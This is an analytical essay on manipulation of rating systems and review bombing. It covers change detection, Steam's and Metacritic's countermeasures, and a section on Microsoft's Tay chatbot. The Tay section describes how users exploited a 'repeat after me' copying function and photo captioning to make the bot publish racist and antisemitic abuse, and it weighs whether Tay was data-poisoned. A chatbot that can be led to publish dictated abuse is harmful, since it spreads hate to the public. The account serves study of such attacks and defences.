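Dai, Jin and colleagues (2012), in *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*, examined the full rating histories of 4,101 Seattle restaurants on the review site Yelp. Their model estimates each restaurant's current quality by giving recent ratings more weight and allowing for differences between reviewers. At the end of the period, between 19% and 41% of restaurants had a simple average rating that differed from the model's estimate by more than 0.15 stars, and between 5% and 19% had one that differed by more than 0.25 stars. The ranges are wide because ratings tended to decline over a restaurant's life, and the researchers could not tell from the data whether the food got worse or later customers were harder to please.

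The gap grew as ratings accumulated, mostly because quality had changed. But a gap of a quarter of a star is tolerable for someone choosing a restaurant, and most averages had a smaller one.

*Beyond Means* (Naumzik, Maarouf and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of predicting future ratings on 121,123 Yelp ratings. Its time-aware model had a 10.2% smaller average error than the simple mean. The model also used the sentiment of the review text and whether other users found a review helpful, so forgetting old ratings accounts for only part of the improvement. The paper's motivating example is an office app with a 4-star average that introduces a subscription and starts getting 2-star ratings. This change is much more abrupt than a restaurant's decline, and a long memory does the most damage in such cases.

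### Waiting for enough evidence

An update threshold might seem to avoid the problem, because the learner can keep a steady score until it has good evidence of a change and then move quickly. Statisticians have studied how long such a learner has to wait. The classic method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which Page introduced in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain how it works. For each vote, the detector calculates how probable that vote would be if opinion had changed, divides by how probable it would be if opinion had not, and takes the logarithm, ℓ. It then updates a running total, *W*:

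*W′ = max(W + ℓ, 0)*

Before a change, ℓ is negative on average and the total stays near zero. Afterwards, ℓ is positive on average and the total climbs until it reaches a threshold and the detector signals a change. A lower threshold gives a faster response but more false alarms. In a simulated example from the survey, where the average shifted slightly after 500 observations, the detector caught the shift 60 observations later with a threshold of 2. A threshold of 1 would have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

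Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, put this compromise on a formal footing. The aim in Lorden's version is to minimise the average delay under the least favourable circumstances, subject to a limit on false alarms. CUSUM comes as close to the best possible delay as one likes when false alarms are rare enough, and in 1986 Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion. The delay is approximately

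*ln(A)/D*

where *A* is the average number of votes between false alarms and *D* is the average evidence per vote, that is, the average of ℓ after a genuine change.

Suppose votes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and average opinion falls by half a point. Then *D* is 0.125. A detector that gives a false alarm once in 10,000 votes needs about 74 votes to detect the fall, and one that gives a false alarm once in a million needs about 111. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer therefore takes only 37 more votes. By comparison, a fading average with a memory ten times as long takes ten times as many votes to respond. A threshold can therefore protect against chance errors with much less delay than a long memory.

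A campaign can deliberately set off an alarm that chance would rarely trigger. In the example above, the threshold for one false alarm in 10,000 votes is 9.2. Each rating of 1 when opinion averages 8 adds 3.4 to the total, so three people could set off the alarm. The operator can prevent this by capping how much evidence one vote may add, but a group would still need only about 74 votes if they resembled those cast after a real half-point fall.

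If a system mistook an organised campaign for a change in opinion, that would not be a false alarm in the statistical sense, because the votes would really have changed. *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* (2019) notes that the usual theory cannot distinguish changes that matter from changes that do not. According to *Adversarially robust change point detection* (2021), detecting real changes may be impossible once half the data is corrupt.

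Changes in opinion are also harder to detect for new products, because the detector has few earlier votes for comparison. According to Tang and colleagues' results, if a change comes after only 100 votes, no method can reliably detect a shift much smaller than a tenth of the votes' typical spread.

### Why no rule based on votes alone can escape

A rule that uses only the votes and their arrival times cannot distinguish a product that breaks and then gets *m* low votes from a working product that gets the same *m* votes, at the same times, from an organised group. The rule's input is identical in both cases, so its output must be too. If it accepts the genuine change within *m* votes, it also accepts a campaign of *m* votes.

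The argument doesn't depend on how the rule works, so it covers medians, change detectors and neural networks as well as averages. It also allows for some randomness in the votes. If the two streams of votes have the same probability distribution, the rule accepts both with the same probability. If their distributions differ slightly, the probabilities of acceptance can differ by at most the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

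It is hard for a group to imitate a real change of opinion exactly, because honest customers usually keep voting. If the group casts 80% of the votes, the other 20% still reflect the old opinion, and a rule could treat that as a warning. But real changes often affect only some customers, as when an update breaks an app on some phones and not others. A group that supplies a share ν of the votes can imitate any genuine change that affects the same share of customers, so a rule that ignores the group must also ignore those customers. A group with a small share can imitate only a change that affects a small share of customers, which also explains the ceiling on its influence.

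Sudden, severe drops in ratings are probably the easiest changes for an organised group to fake, since everyone involved just gives the lowest rating. They are also the changes that customers most need to hear about quickly.

Resnick and Sami proved a related result for recommendation systems in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*. They considered an attacker who controls up to *n* fake accounts, and asked how much useful information a system must discard to keep the total damage below a limit *c*. In the worst case, the loss from each genuine rater is at least proportional to log(*n*/*c*). The proof uses fake accounts that rate at random. The system needs many ratings to tell such an account from a well-informed person, and has to restrict both until it can. If the attacker can create unlimited accounts, a system that resists the attack must discard everything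 that genuine raters contribute.

### Evidence from outside the votes

The argument stops applying when the learner has information besides the votes, such as who cast them. Resnick and Sami's own method, the Influence Limiter, keeps a record of whether each person's past ratings made predictions more accurate. It lets someone with a good record move a prediction a long way, but allows a newcomer to do very little damage. With *c* = 1, the information lost grows with the logarithm of the number of fake accounts, so protecting against 10,000 of them loses only twice as much as protecting against 100.

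That may still be too much for a review site. Naumzik and colleagues found that 71% of the raters in their Yelp data had written only one review, so most would have had no earlier record. A sudden fault is likely to bring in many first-time reviewers, and the limits would suppress their ratings along with the fake ones. The guarantee also covers only the immediate effect of each rating, not any influence on later predictions.

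The cost of a vote matters too. In *Impact of Trust Management and Information Sharing to Adversarial Cost*, Vu, Papaioannou and Aberer analyse what an adversary must spend to manipulate a ranking, reasoning that a higher position brings in more revenue. If only buyers can rate a $60 game, 2,000 false ratings from new buyers cost $120,000, while genuine customers pay nothing extra to rate it. The rule does little against a campaign by existing customers, who have already paid.

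A site's operators may also know something about how long campaigns usually last. Suppose a campaign casts 2,000 votes on its first day and half as many on each day after that, while ordinary customers cast 50 a day. On the tenth day the campaign supplies only about four votes out of 54. If the product had really broken, all 50 ordinary votes would still be low. A site that waits ten days before changing its score could tell these two cases apart, but it would show an outdated score in the meantime. A group that kept voting in large numbers for longer than ten days could still change the score.

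Random sampling avoids much of this delay. Suppose 2,000 of a game's 50,000 owners join a campaign. If the site asks 100 randomly chosen owners to rate the game and they all reply, about four will be campaigners, and their ratings of 1 will lower an average of 8 by only about 0.28 points. In the earlier example, 2,000 people voting freely halved the score of a 30-day window. If an update breaks the game for everybody, the 100 replies will show it at once.

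The site could also use such a sample to choose its memory length. Khodadadian describes a method that runs several estimates with different memories side by side and favours those that best match extra, unbiased observations. The method's total expected squared error is at most that of the best estimate plus a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of estimates. Some owners will ignore the invitation, and angry ones may be more likely to reply. But a group cannot get its members more invitations by organising, unless they buy more copies.

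## Microsoft Tay: what the record shows about its sixteen hours

Security specialists list Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a case of poisoning. Microsoft withdrew it within a day of release because users had got it to post racist and antisemitic abuse, but it is much less clear that Tay learned this abuse from them. Many of its worst posts copied text a user had just typed, and Microsoft has not published the records that would show where the rest came from.

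### From launch to shutdown

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) quotes the company's description of it as an experiment in "conversational understanding", aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24. The developers built it from public data and material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Microsoft told users that Tay would get smarter the more they chatted with it.

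Tay sent over 96,000 tweets in the 16 hours between its first message and its last, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019). That is about 100 a minute. MIT Technology Review reported that it had more than 50,000 followers.

The most detailed timeline of the campaign comes from Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, who wrote about Tay on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Thomas found that a thread about Tay opened at 11:00 on launch day on /pol/, a section of the anonymous message board 4chan. For almost six hours, people baited the bot more or less at random. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay would copy any text sent after the request "repeat after me". Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions on /pol/. Thomas doesn't give a time zone, so it is hard to say how long Tay stayed online after that.

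BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* adds that word also spread on a similar board, 8chan, and that other people joined in once they saw the trick working. The posted instructions are good evidence of a coordinated campaign, but some people who used the trick were probably onlookers, and no one has published a count of either group.

Microsoft took Tay offline that night, deleted many of the offensive tweets, and gave several explanations over the next two days. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, quotes the first: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." In another statement on 24 March, quoted in Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016), the company blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee,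 a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, published an apology that described a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

PCWorld pointed out that Lee did not explain how the attack worked. Microsoft also did not say whether its developers had added the copying function on purpose, how often Tay updated itself, or whether something one user taught it could affect its replies to another. In its first statement, the company did attribute the bad replies to learning, but the phrase "commenting skills" in its second would fit a simple copying function equally well.

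Tay returned by accident on 30 March. Fortune (2016) reported that the bot tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, swamping the feeds of more than 200,000 followers until Microsoft made the account private. The Independent's *TayTweets* reports that the company said it had "inadvertently activated" Tay during testing, and also mentions a few foul-mouthed tweets and one about smoking cannabis. Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* guessed that the repeated message was an automatic reply to people who wrote too often, and that Tay had started triggering it by replying to itself. If so, the repeated messages came from a fixed rule rather than from anything users had taught the bot.

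### Copying, captions and undictated replies

Tay's offensive posts included racist and antisemitic abuse, praise of Hitler, Holocaust denial, attacks on feminists and insults of individuals such as the game developer Zoe Quinn. The posts arose in at least three ways, only one of which could have involved learning.

The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest repeated what users had asked it to say (the AI Incident Database preserves the article). In an exchange that BuzzFeed News reproduces, a user first tried to draw an antisemitic remark out of Tay through ordinary conversation, and Tay declined to comment. The user then started the "repeat after me" game, and Tay posted the remark. A screenshot of the final tweet without the request above it made the remark look spontaneous.

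This method takes one short exchange per offensive tweet, and repetition doesn't make it more effective. A longer memory or a higher update threshold would have made no difference, because the text passes straight from the user to the public. A bot that learns nothing has the same weakness. Ingram recalls that Coca-Cola had launched a bot a year earlier to retweet messages from fans, and the publisher Gawker Media got it to retweet passages from *Mein Kampf*.

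Users could also manipulate Tay with pictures. It could circle a face in a user's photograph and post a message over it, and users soon sent it pictures of Hitler. *TayAndYou*, an essay on the website Smerity.com, says that the feature drew on a small number of phrases. An innocent phrase can become offensive over the wrong face, so this method also required no learning.

Tay also gave offensive replies that users had not dictated. When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered that "it was made up". When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it produced a garbled sentence that called Hitler the inventor of atheism. A reporter for MIT Technology Review got a crude sexual remark about a singer after some mild teasing about pop music. Popular Science's *Here’s How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* also reports that Tay generated some of its most offensive tweets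 itself.

Tay's replies were often inconsistent when users had not dictated them. The Verge's article, part of which appears on Zeus News, lists tweets from a 15-hour span in which Tay called feminism a cancer and also said it loved feminism. Its replies about Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, ranged from admiring to hostile. A bot that drew at random on a large store of other people's remarks would behave like this, whether or not it had learned anything that day. If the campaign had influenced Tay, the bot's later replies on a topic should have been more hostile than its earlier ones. Checking this would require a full set of timestamped replies.

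### Did Tay learn from its attackers?

BuzzFeed News reported that users fed Tay hateful language, partly through its "repeat after me" game, until Tay produced such language on its own. In most of the article's examples, however, Tay was repeating what users had dictated. As evidence that Tay learned from users, BuzzFeed News relied mainly on Microsoft's description before the launch, when the researcher Kati London said that Tay would get smarter as people talked to it.

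A stronger version of this account has official backing. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced a catalogue of attacks on such systems, which Microsoft released in October 2020 with MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, and 11 other organisations. The catalogue is now MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020). According to its entry "Tay Poisoning", attackers used the copying function to skew Tay's data towards abusive language, and Tay then repeated such language to innocent users unprompted. The entry lists Microsoft as the reporter of the incident.

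Microsoft was in a position to know, but the entry cites no logs or internal analysis. Its only sources are Lee's post, two public databases of AI failures and an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. That article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, makes much the same claim. The entry is therefore weaker evidence than its official status suggests, because it may only repeat what journalists had already written.

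Thomas argued that the copying function was a fixed rule, because software that learns to chat does not normally learn to carry out commands such as "repeat after me". Tay clearly had other fixed rules, including a standard reply about Gamergate, a controversy over sexism in video games. In a later post, Thomas noted that ALICE, an older open-source chatbot, has a rule for the same phrase, and concluded that Tay used ALICE's rules or similar ones. The resemblance makes this plausible but does not prove that Microsoft used ALICE's code, and Thomas acknowledged having no access to Tay's software.

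Thomas at first also believed that Tay stored the dictated phrases and reused them in later conversations. He withdrew the claim after searching for examples and finding none. He did find one offensive reply that did not follow a "repeat after me", the one about Gervais, and judged it a typical error of a program that assembles sentences from a large body of text.

Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist whose discovery prompted Thomas's research, went further. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, Ottenheimer reports analysing tens of thousands of tweets and finding that dictation almost always caused the objectionable ones. However, Ottenheimer published only a small, non-random sample, and "almost always" leaves room for exceptions. Even a small number would matter, because a few hundred learned replies to strangers would be under 1% of Tay's output but still evidence of poisoning.

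*TayAndYou* argues instead that the replies users had not dictated came from training data that was toxic before the launch. Its main example is a witty reply that duplicated a tweet from a month earlier. The essay predicts that most of Tay's celebrated or notorious replies would prove to be near-copies of old tweets, and says it is entirely possible that Tay did not learn from its conversations at all. The duplicate shows that Tay could reproduce old text, but the essay does not count how many offensive replies were copied this way. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay, also described it as a search engine. There is no way to check that claim.

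The technology site Ars Technica could not tell whether the copying function was built in or learned. Thomas's argument makes a built-in rule more likely, but Tay could have copied text under such a rule and also stored it for later use.

### What evidence would settle it

An undictated reply could have come from data that Microsoft collected before the launch, from the conversation in progress, or from material that Tay had stored from other users. Only the last would mean that a campaign had changed how Tay treated everyone else. Each source would leave different traces:

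| Source of an undictated offensive reply | What Microsoft's records would show |
|---|---|
| Data from before the launch | An untouched copy of Tay from the morning of 23 March gives similar replies to the same questions |
| The conversation in progress | Such replies go mainly to users who have just raised the idea themselves |
| Material stored from other users | Replies to strangers get worse during the day and reuse phrases that earlier users supplied |

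According to Ethics Unwrapped, a user suggested to Tay that Jews were probably behind the 9/11 attacks, and Tay soon tweeted the claim as fact. The tweet may have been a result of learning, but a bot that merely rephrased its users' latest messages would also have produced it, without retaining the claim after the conversation ended.

Microsoft's description of Tay is ambiguous about whether what it learned from one user affected its conversations with others. Snopes quotes the full sentence, in which Microsoft says that Tay gets smarter "so the experience can be more personalized for you". *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi* (Walker, 2016) quotes a developer who also seems to have meant that Tay would learn how to speak to each individual user. If Tay kept what it learned from each person separate, thousands of hostile users could have corrupted their own conversations without affecting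 anyone else's.

Microsoft has not published the complete, timestamped logs, the training data, the code for the copying function or an account of how and when Tay updated itself, all of which would be needed to settle the matter. Outsiders have had to rely on surviving tweets and screenshots, many of which came from the attackers, and could not see conversations on Kik and GroupMe. Without the logs, they also cannot measure the campaign share or the displacement, so any estimate of what a learning delay would have stopped has to start from an assumption about how Tay learned.

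Thomas quotes the developer of a much smaller chatbot who did find the cause of its behaviour in the logs. The bot had started making racist remarks a day or two after its launch, and the developer traced them to a single vitriolic user. Instead of resetting the bot, the developer let it keep talking to other people. A few months later it was much less racist but still lapsed from time to time. This is one person's account from an internet forum, but it fits what we would expect of a system that learns quickly and gradually forgets, since one user changed the bot within days and ordinary conversation took months to undo most of the effect.

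### The comparison with XiaoIce

Microsoft had some reason to expect a better outcome. In the apology, Lee wrote that 40 million people were using XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Ars Technica instead reported 40 million conversations without major incident. By either count, XiaoIce had far more experience with the public than Tay ever got.

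Tay and XiaoIce differed in too many ways for XiaoIce to serve as an experimental control. Tay talked with users on Twitter, where anyone could watch an attack succeed and join in. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* says the choice of a public medium exposed Tay's learning to trolls. People also used XiaoIce differently. A Microsoft researcher quoted by Ethics Unwrapped wrote that many saw it as a friend and confided in it. People who use a chatbot that way have little reason to make it abusive.

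Censorship is another difference, and New America notes that XiaoIce operated where the state restricts speech more tightly. That could have deterred users from political provocations, or led Microsoft to filter the bot's replies more strictly. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. BuzzFeed News reports that Microsoft had no such trouble with a similar bot it had released in Japan, which has no comparable censorship.

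If XiaoIce did learn from its users, its age may also have helped. By March 2016 it had had more than a year of ordinary conversations, while Tay was attacked on its first day. A chatbot with few stored remarks may be easier to manipulate, like a product with few ratings. This is speculation, since Microsoft has not said whether the two bots learned in the same way or whether XiaoIce had a copying function.

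Tay's case proves that people organising on a message board could make a large company's chatbot publish abuse within a day, despite what Lee described as stress tests, filters and user studies. A single case cannot show how often this happens to public chatbots, because those that nobody attacks, or that withstand an attack, seldom make the news. It also cannot show that fast learning was the cause, because there was no slower-learning version of Tay for comparison.

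### The fixes that people proposed in 2016

Suggestions for repairing Tay came quickly. Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst whom Ingram cites, proposed a blacklist of terms, a narrower range of replies, and human moderation for the first few days, even if that slowed Tay down. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (30 March 2016), Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, listed the "obvious" remedies already in circulation. These included a blacklist, moderation, and preventing Tay from learning from a single user or using newly learned material when speaking publicly.

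Accounts differ on whether Tay had a list of banned words. Ingram saw no sign of automated filters, while sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some for vulgarity. Such a list would have caught slurs, but not "it was made up", which is offensive only as an answer to a question about the Holocaust. To prevent that answer, Microsoft would have needed to block the topic, as it had done by giving Tay prepared replies about the death of Eric Garner, a Black man whom a police officer had put in a chokehold.

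A bot that refuses to learn from a single user has an update threshold that counts people instead of messages. This rule would have protected the small bot in Thomas's example, which one user corrupted, but it is a much weaker defence against a message board. If Tay had adopted a phrase only after 20 different accounts had used it, a lone vandal would have needed 20 accounts, but a popular thread could have supplied 20 people within minutes. Tay would also have needed to see harmless new slang from 20 accounts before adopting it.

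A ban on using new material in public tweets works as a delay, and a one-day delay would have kept anything Tay learned from the campaign out of its tweets. Whether the ban would also have stopped Tay from repeating text that users dictated depends on how the developers wrote it. A filter on learned phrases would have let dictated text through. A rule that somebody must review users' words before Tay could tweet them would have blocked it, but would also have prevented Tay from picking up the day's jokes and news from the people it was supposed to sound like.

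Human moderators spending ten seconds on each of Tay's 96,000 tweets would have needed about 267 hours to check them all, which 17 people could have done in 16 hours without a break. Microsoft could have afforded that for a launch, though probably not indefinitely for a free chatbot.

Hammond thought that none of these measures addressed the real problem, which was that Tay did not understand what it was saying. He proposed giving it just enough knowledge to recognise when a user was trying to manipulate it. Tay could then have called the person out, and named its source whenever it used a newly learned "fact" in a public tweet. Hammond expected the shame to deter even the nastiest attackers. That seems optimistic, because the attackers were anonymous and proud of their work, and Ottenheimer noticed that they rarely deleted the evidence that they had dictated Tay's words. Naming the source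 might still have helped, because a screenshot is much less funny when it credits the user who dictated the words.

The maker of another chatbot, Mitsuku, described a stricter arrangement to Mind Matters (2018). Mitsuku could learn new things from a user, but it used them with other users only after a human had approved them. The maker said that people from 4chan had tried to corrupt the bot and failed. This is a developer's claim about their own product, but the design does separate what one user can change from what all users see. How quickly the bot learns for everyone depends on the reviewer, because true and useful facts wait in the same queue as abuse, and the queue grows with the number of people who talk to the bot.

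## Review bombing and the changes review sites made

Campaigns against review scores are easier to study than the attack on Tay because the ratings are public and some sites have explained how they respond. Sites have changed how far back their scores count ratings, added thresholds and delays, and checked who is voting. Each of these measures also holds back or discards some honest opinions.

### Open rating pages: Spore, Kunai and The Last of Us Part II

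The journalist Ben Kuchera made one of the first known uses of the term "review bombing" in 2008, according to *Defusing the Bomb*, a dissertation on campaigns on Steam (Ribeiro, 2026). Writing in Ars Technica, he used it to describe a flood of bad Amazon reviews of the video game Spore. Some buyers found the game dull, but many objected to its copy protection, or digital rights management (DRM), which let them install it only three times. Kuchera thought the tactic nasty, because shoppers who had not heard of the campaign might conclude that the game was bad. Still, the installation limit was part of the product, and shoppers might want to know about it.

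In February 2020 one person lowered the user score of the game Kunai from 8.1 to 1.7 within a day on Metacritic, a site that collects reviews of games, films and other media. The person registered many accounts with new email addresses, to show that an individual could do it. If the score was a plain average and every fake rating was a 0, the campaign must have supplied about 79% of all ratings, or nearly four for every earlier one. Medians and trimmed means also fail against a majority that large. The underlying weakness was that anyone could vote again by creating another email address.

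Metacritic had no policy at the time for identifying such attacks, and deleting fake votes afterwards can skew a score in the other direction. In the same month, one person with many accounts attacked another game, AI: The Somnium Files. Before anyone knew the cause, its director asked fans for help, and they posted praise to compensate. Metacritic then removed the hostile reviews but left the fans' praise, which briefly made the game the site's highest-rated Nintendo Switch game of all time.

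The Last of Us Part II drew many more reviewers. Within two days of its release in June 2020, it had almost 30,000 user reviews on Metacritic and a score of 3.5. Cantone and colleagues found that low ratings given for ideological reasons provoked a grassroots "counter-bombing", in which other users tried to offset them. Both groups were trying to move the average, so even a recovery in the score would have been poor evidence of what ordinary players thought.

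Metacritic responded by refusing user reviews of a new game for the first 36 hours and asking people to spend the time playing it. The delay blocks reviews from people who have barely started, but it also holds back warnings from early buyers who discover within an hour that the game crashes. Those warnings would be most useful on the first day, when other people are deciding whether to buy.

Delaying user reviews also doesn't ensure that reviewers have played the game. The day after Grand Theft Auto VI came out in November 2026, its Metacritic user score was as low as 3.7, and some reviewers admitted that they had not played it. The score later settled at about 5.6. A waiting period at launch cannot protect games that are already on sale. Fans of Grand Theft Auto VI attacked other highly rated titles in the same period and lowered the score of that year's remake of The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina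 of Time from 9.6 to 8.3.

### Checking tickets and purchases

Rotten Tomatoes, which collects reviews of films and television, announced in February 2019 that it would stop accepting user reviews of a film before its release. Few people outside preview audiences have seen a film by then, so the rule excludes few reviews from people who have watched it. A hostile group can wait for opening day, but ordinary viewers will be voting by then too, so the group's share of the votes should be smaller.

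The site also began to verify that reviewers had bought a ticket, using records from the online seller Fandango and cinema chains such as AMC, Regal and Cinemark. This is an identity check, which uses evidence from outside the votes. It makes a false vote cost as much as a cinema ticket, while the score still responds to genuine viewers as quickly as before. However, the site gives less weight to viewers whose purchases it cannot confirm, such as someone who paid cash at an independent cinema.

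Ticket records can't show whether a reviewer has watched a television series. Ribeiro lists several series among the targets of later campaigns, including The Lord of the Rings: The Rings of Power in 2022 and The Acolyte in 2024.

Some of the best evidence that verification matters comes from hotel reviews. In *Promotional Reviews* (2014), Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier compared reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, where only customers could post, and TripAdvisor, where anyone could. They reasoned that independent hotels with single-property owners gained most from faking reviews. These hotels had relatively more good reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, and their neighbours had relatively more bad ones. Comparing the same hotel on two sites largely rules out differences in quality as an explanation. However, the study concerns businesses that fake reviews for profit, not protests by real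 customers.

According to Steamworks, anyone who has played a product on Steam can review it, but only reviews from accounts that bought it there count towards its score. A review from someone who bought an activation key from another shop, or played during a free weekend, doesn't count.

Ribeiro's dissertation, which covers more than 103 million Steam reviews collected between July 2024 and February 2025, gives an idea of who takes part in campaigns on a site with such rules. In the data, 260,439 people had posted during a review bomb. The median review from those periods came from someone with about 125 hours in the game, compared with about 100 hours for other reviews. Only about 10% of the participants had taken part in more than one review bomb, and 1.38% in more than two. Earlier studies of individual campaigns had described the participants as mostly new or barely active accounts.

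This suggests that Steam's rules keep out throwaway accounts but not a game's regular players. However, Ribeiro counted everyone who posted during a review bomb as a participant, including people who had just finished the game and knew nothing about the dispute. That would make the two groups being compared look more alike than they are.

### Steam's recent score and histograms

Until May 2016, Steam showed one score for each game, the percentage of all reviews that were positive. Valve (2016) explained that this was easy to understand but did not suit games that had changed a lot since release. It therefore added the score for the past 30 days for games that met the minimum age and number of reviews mentioned earlier.

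Steam therefore shows a recent score beside an overall score. A buyer can see from the recent score that an update has ruined a game, and from the overall score that earlier customers liked it. The recent score is easier to attack. In September 2017 players review-bombed Firewatch after its developer announced copyright claims against the YouTube star PewDiePie, who had used a racial slur in a broadcast. GameSpot's *Valve Is Addressing Steam's "Review-Bombing" Problem, Here's How* reported that the game's recent score dropped to "Mixed" while its overall score remained "Very Positive".

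Valve considered and rejected several stronger measures that month, and Total Gaming Network reproduces much of its explanation. Valve could have removed the score and left people to read the reviews, but players had asked for a summary. It could also have locked reviews temporarily when activity looked abnormal. Valve was confident that a complaint that really affected buyers would still lower the score after the lock ended, but it did not want to restrict players' ability to voice their opinions.

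The remaining idea was to base scores on even more recent reviews, so that a campaign's votes would drop out sooner. Valve objected that this would make every game's score fluctuate more and perhaps become less accurate, even if nobody was attacking the game. The formula for noise and lag shows the same drawback of a short memory.

Instead, Valve added a histogram to each game's page, showing the numbers of positive and negative reviews over the game's lifetime. Anyone who notices a spike can click on it and read a sample of reviews from that time. Firewatch's page also carried a warning, quoted by GamesBeat, of a "high volume of negative reviews" between 11 and 16 September. The histogram doesn't change the score, so it adds no inertia. Buyers have to judge for themselves whether the votes reflect a real problem, which takes some effort.

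PC Gamer (2017) raised the further objection that a large red bar would remain on the page as a trophy for the people who had created it, and might encourage them to continue. *Steam considers preventing review bombs, adds graphs instead* (Wawro, 2017) reported that Valve was open to changing the approach later.

Valve also observed that most games' reviews slowly get worse even if the game stays the same. Its theory is that the people most confident of liking a game buy it first. The same process might explain the declining restaurant ratings in the Yelp study described earlier. It also means that a product's lifetime score tends to be higher than the rating later buyers would give it, with or without a campaign.

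### Excluding whole periods

In March 2019 Valve decided to alter the score after all. According to its announcement, reproduced in Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores*, a program monitors all games on Steam for unusual review activity but does not identify the cause. It alerts a team at Valve, which investigates by reading reviews and community discussions. If the team decides that the surge is an "off-topic review bomb", it marks the period and notifies the developer. Steam then leaves all reviews from that period, positive and negative, out of the score. The reviews remain readable, and users can change a setting to include them in the scores they see.

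In this program, an unusual number of votes triggers an investigation instead of a faster update. Staff then use evidence other than the votes to distinguish a broken product from an organised protest. When Valve ran the program over Steam's entire history, it found many reasons for abnormal activity, of which off-topic campaigns were only a small part. An automatic rule that discarded every surge would therefore have discarded mostly surges with other causes.

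According to Game Developer's *Valve wasn't 'really sure what to do'*, the system first took effect on the Borderlands series, after the announcement that Borderlands 3 would be exclusive to the rival Epic Games Store. For Borderlands 2, the marked period ran from 3 to 15 April 2019. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve say they addressed 44 "review bombs" on Steam last year* (2020) reported that Valve intervened in 44 cases that year.

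| Measure | Type | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Steam's 30-day score (2016) | Short memory beside a long one | The recent score is easier to attack |
| Steam's histogram (2017) | None, because the score does not change | Buyers have to investigate, and the spike stays on display |
| Steam's excluded periods (2019) | Threshold followed by human judgement | Honest reviews from the period do not count |
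| Steam's purchase rule | Identity check | Players who got the game elsewhere do not count |
| Rotten Tomatoes' ban before release (2019) | Delay | Preview audiences cannot warn others |
| Rotten Tomatoes' ticket records (2019) | Identity check | Viewers without a confirmed ticket get less weight |
| Metacritic's 36-hour wait (2020) | Delay | Early buyers cannot report faults on the first day |

### How many honest reviews Steam discards

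Valve admitted in its announcement that honest reviews posted during a marked period would not count, because its staff could not read every review. It still expected scores to remain accurate, since review bombs tend to be temporary.

Ribeiro's data help show the scale of the loss. After removing doubtful cases, the dissertation examined 292,916 reviews from 89 marked periods, one for each of 89 games. The median share of negative reviews in these periods was over 50%, while at other times about 80% of the same games had a share below 20%. The surges of hostility were therefore real, but in a typical case up to half of the excluded reviews recommended the game. Some of those may have been counter-votes from fans, but others must have come from people simply reviewing a game they liked.

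The length of the marked periods makes this worse. Valve tells developers on Steamworks that a surge calms down after a few days, yet most of the marked periods in Ribeiro's data lasted between 10 and 100 days. Suppose a game normally gets 50 reviews a day and a campaign lasts three days. If Valve marks 30 days, it discards about 1,350 ordinary reviews from the 27 days after the campaign. Marking a period closer to the length of the surge would avoid most of that loss.

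For many games, excluding the marked period hardly affects the lifetime score. In 40% of cases, the period held less than 1% of the game's reviews, so removing it could change the percentage of positive reviews by at most about one point. The period for Halo Infinite contained 898 reviews, or 0.25% of the total. Their many older reviews already protected these games, and exclusion mattered mainly for their 30-day score. By contrast, the marked period for Feed the Cups lasted about a month and produced 7,752 reviews, nearly 60% of all it had ever received.

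Valve also makes mistakes. Ribeiro initially found 118 games with a mark and rejected 29 of them. In seven cases the reviews showed no consistent off-topic complaint. One of these was Tools Up!, whose critics mostly wrote about the game itself, including its lack of a multiplayer mode. Four games had marks lasting more than 123 days, apparently in error, and two had fewer than 300 reviews in total, including Chicken Bomb, which had six. The other 16 had received waves of praise, which Ribeiro excluded because the dissertation defines review bombing as negative.

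These figures cover only part of what Valve has done. Ribeiro's final data contain nine episodes from 2019, when Valve reported 44 interventions. The dissertation probably missed many episodes because it relied on marks still visible on store pages several years later and recorded only one episode per game.

Software does not yet seem able to replace the human reviewers. Ribeiro trained several programs to identify 30-day periods that overlapped with one of Valve's marks, using the meaning of the reviews, their timing and the share that were negative. The best program scored 0.67 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of true cases a program finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The test treated Valve's marks as the truth, so some of the apparent errors may have been Valve's.

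### Deciding what is off-topic

Valve calls a surge of reviews off-topic if its subject is unrelated to how likely future buyers are to be happy with the game. Its staff debated at length how to treat campaigns about issues such as DRM and changes to licence terms, and decided to count them as off-topic, according to the announcement in Shacknews. They argued that the typical player does not care much about these issues, and that players who do will look beyond the score.

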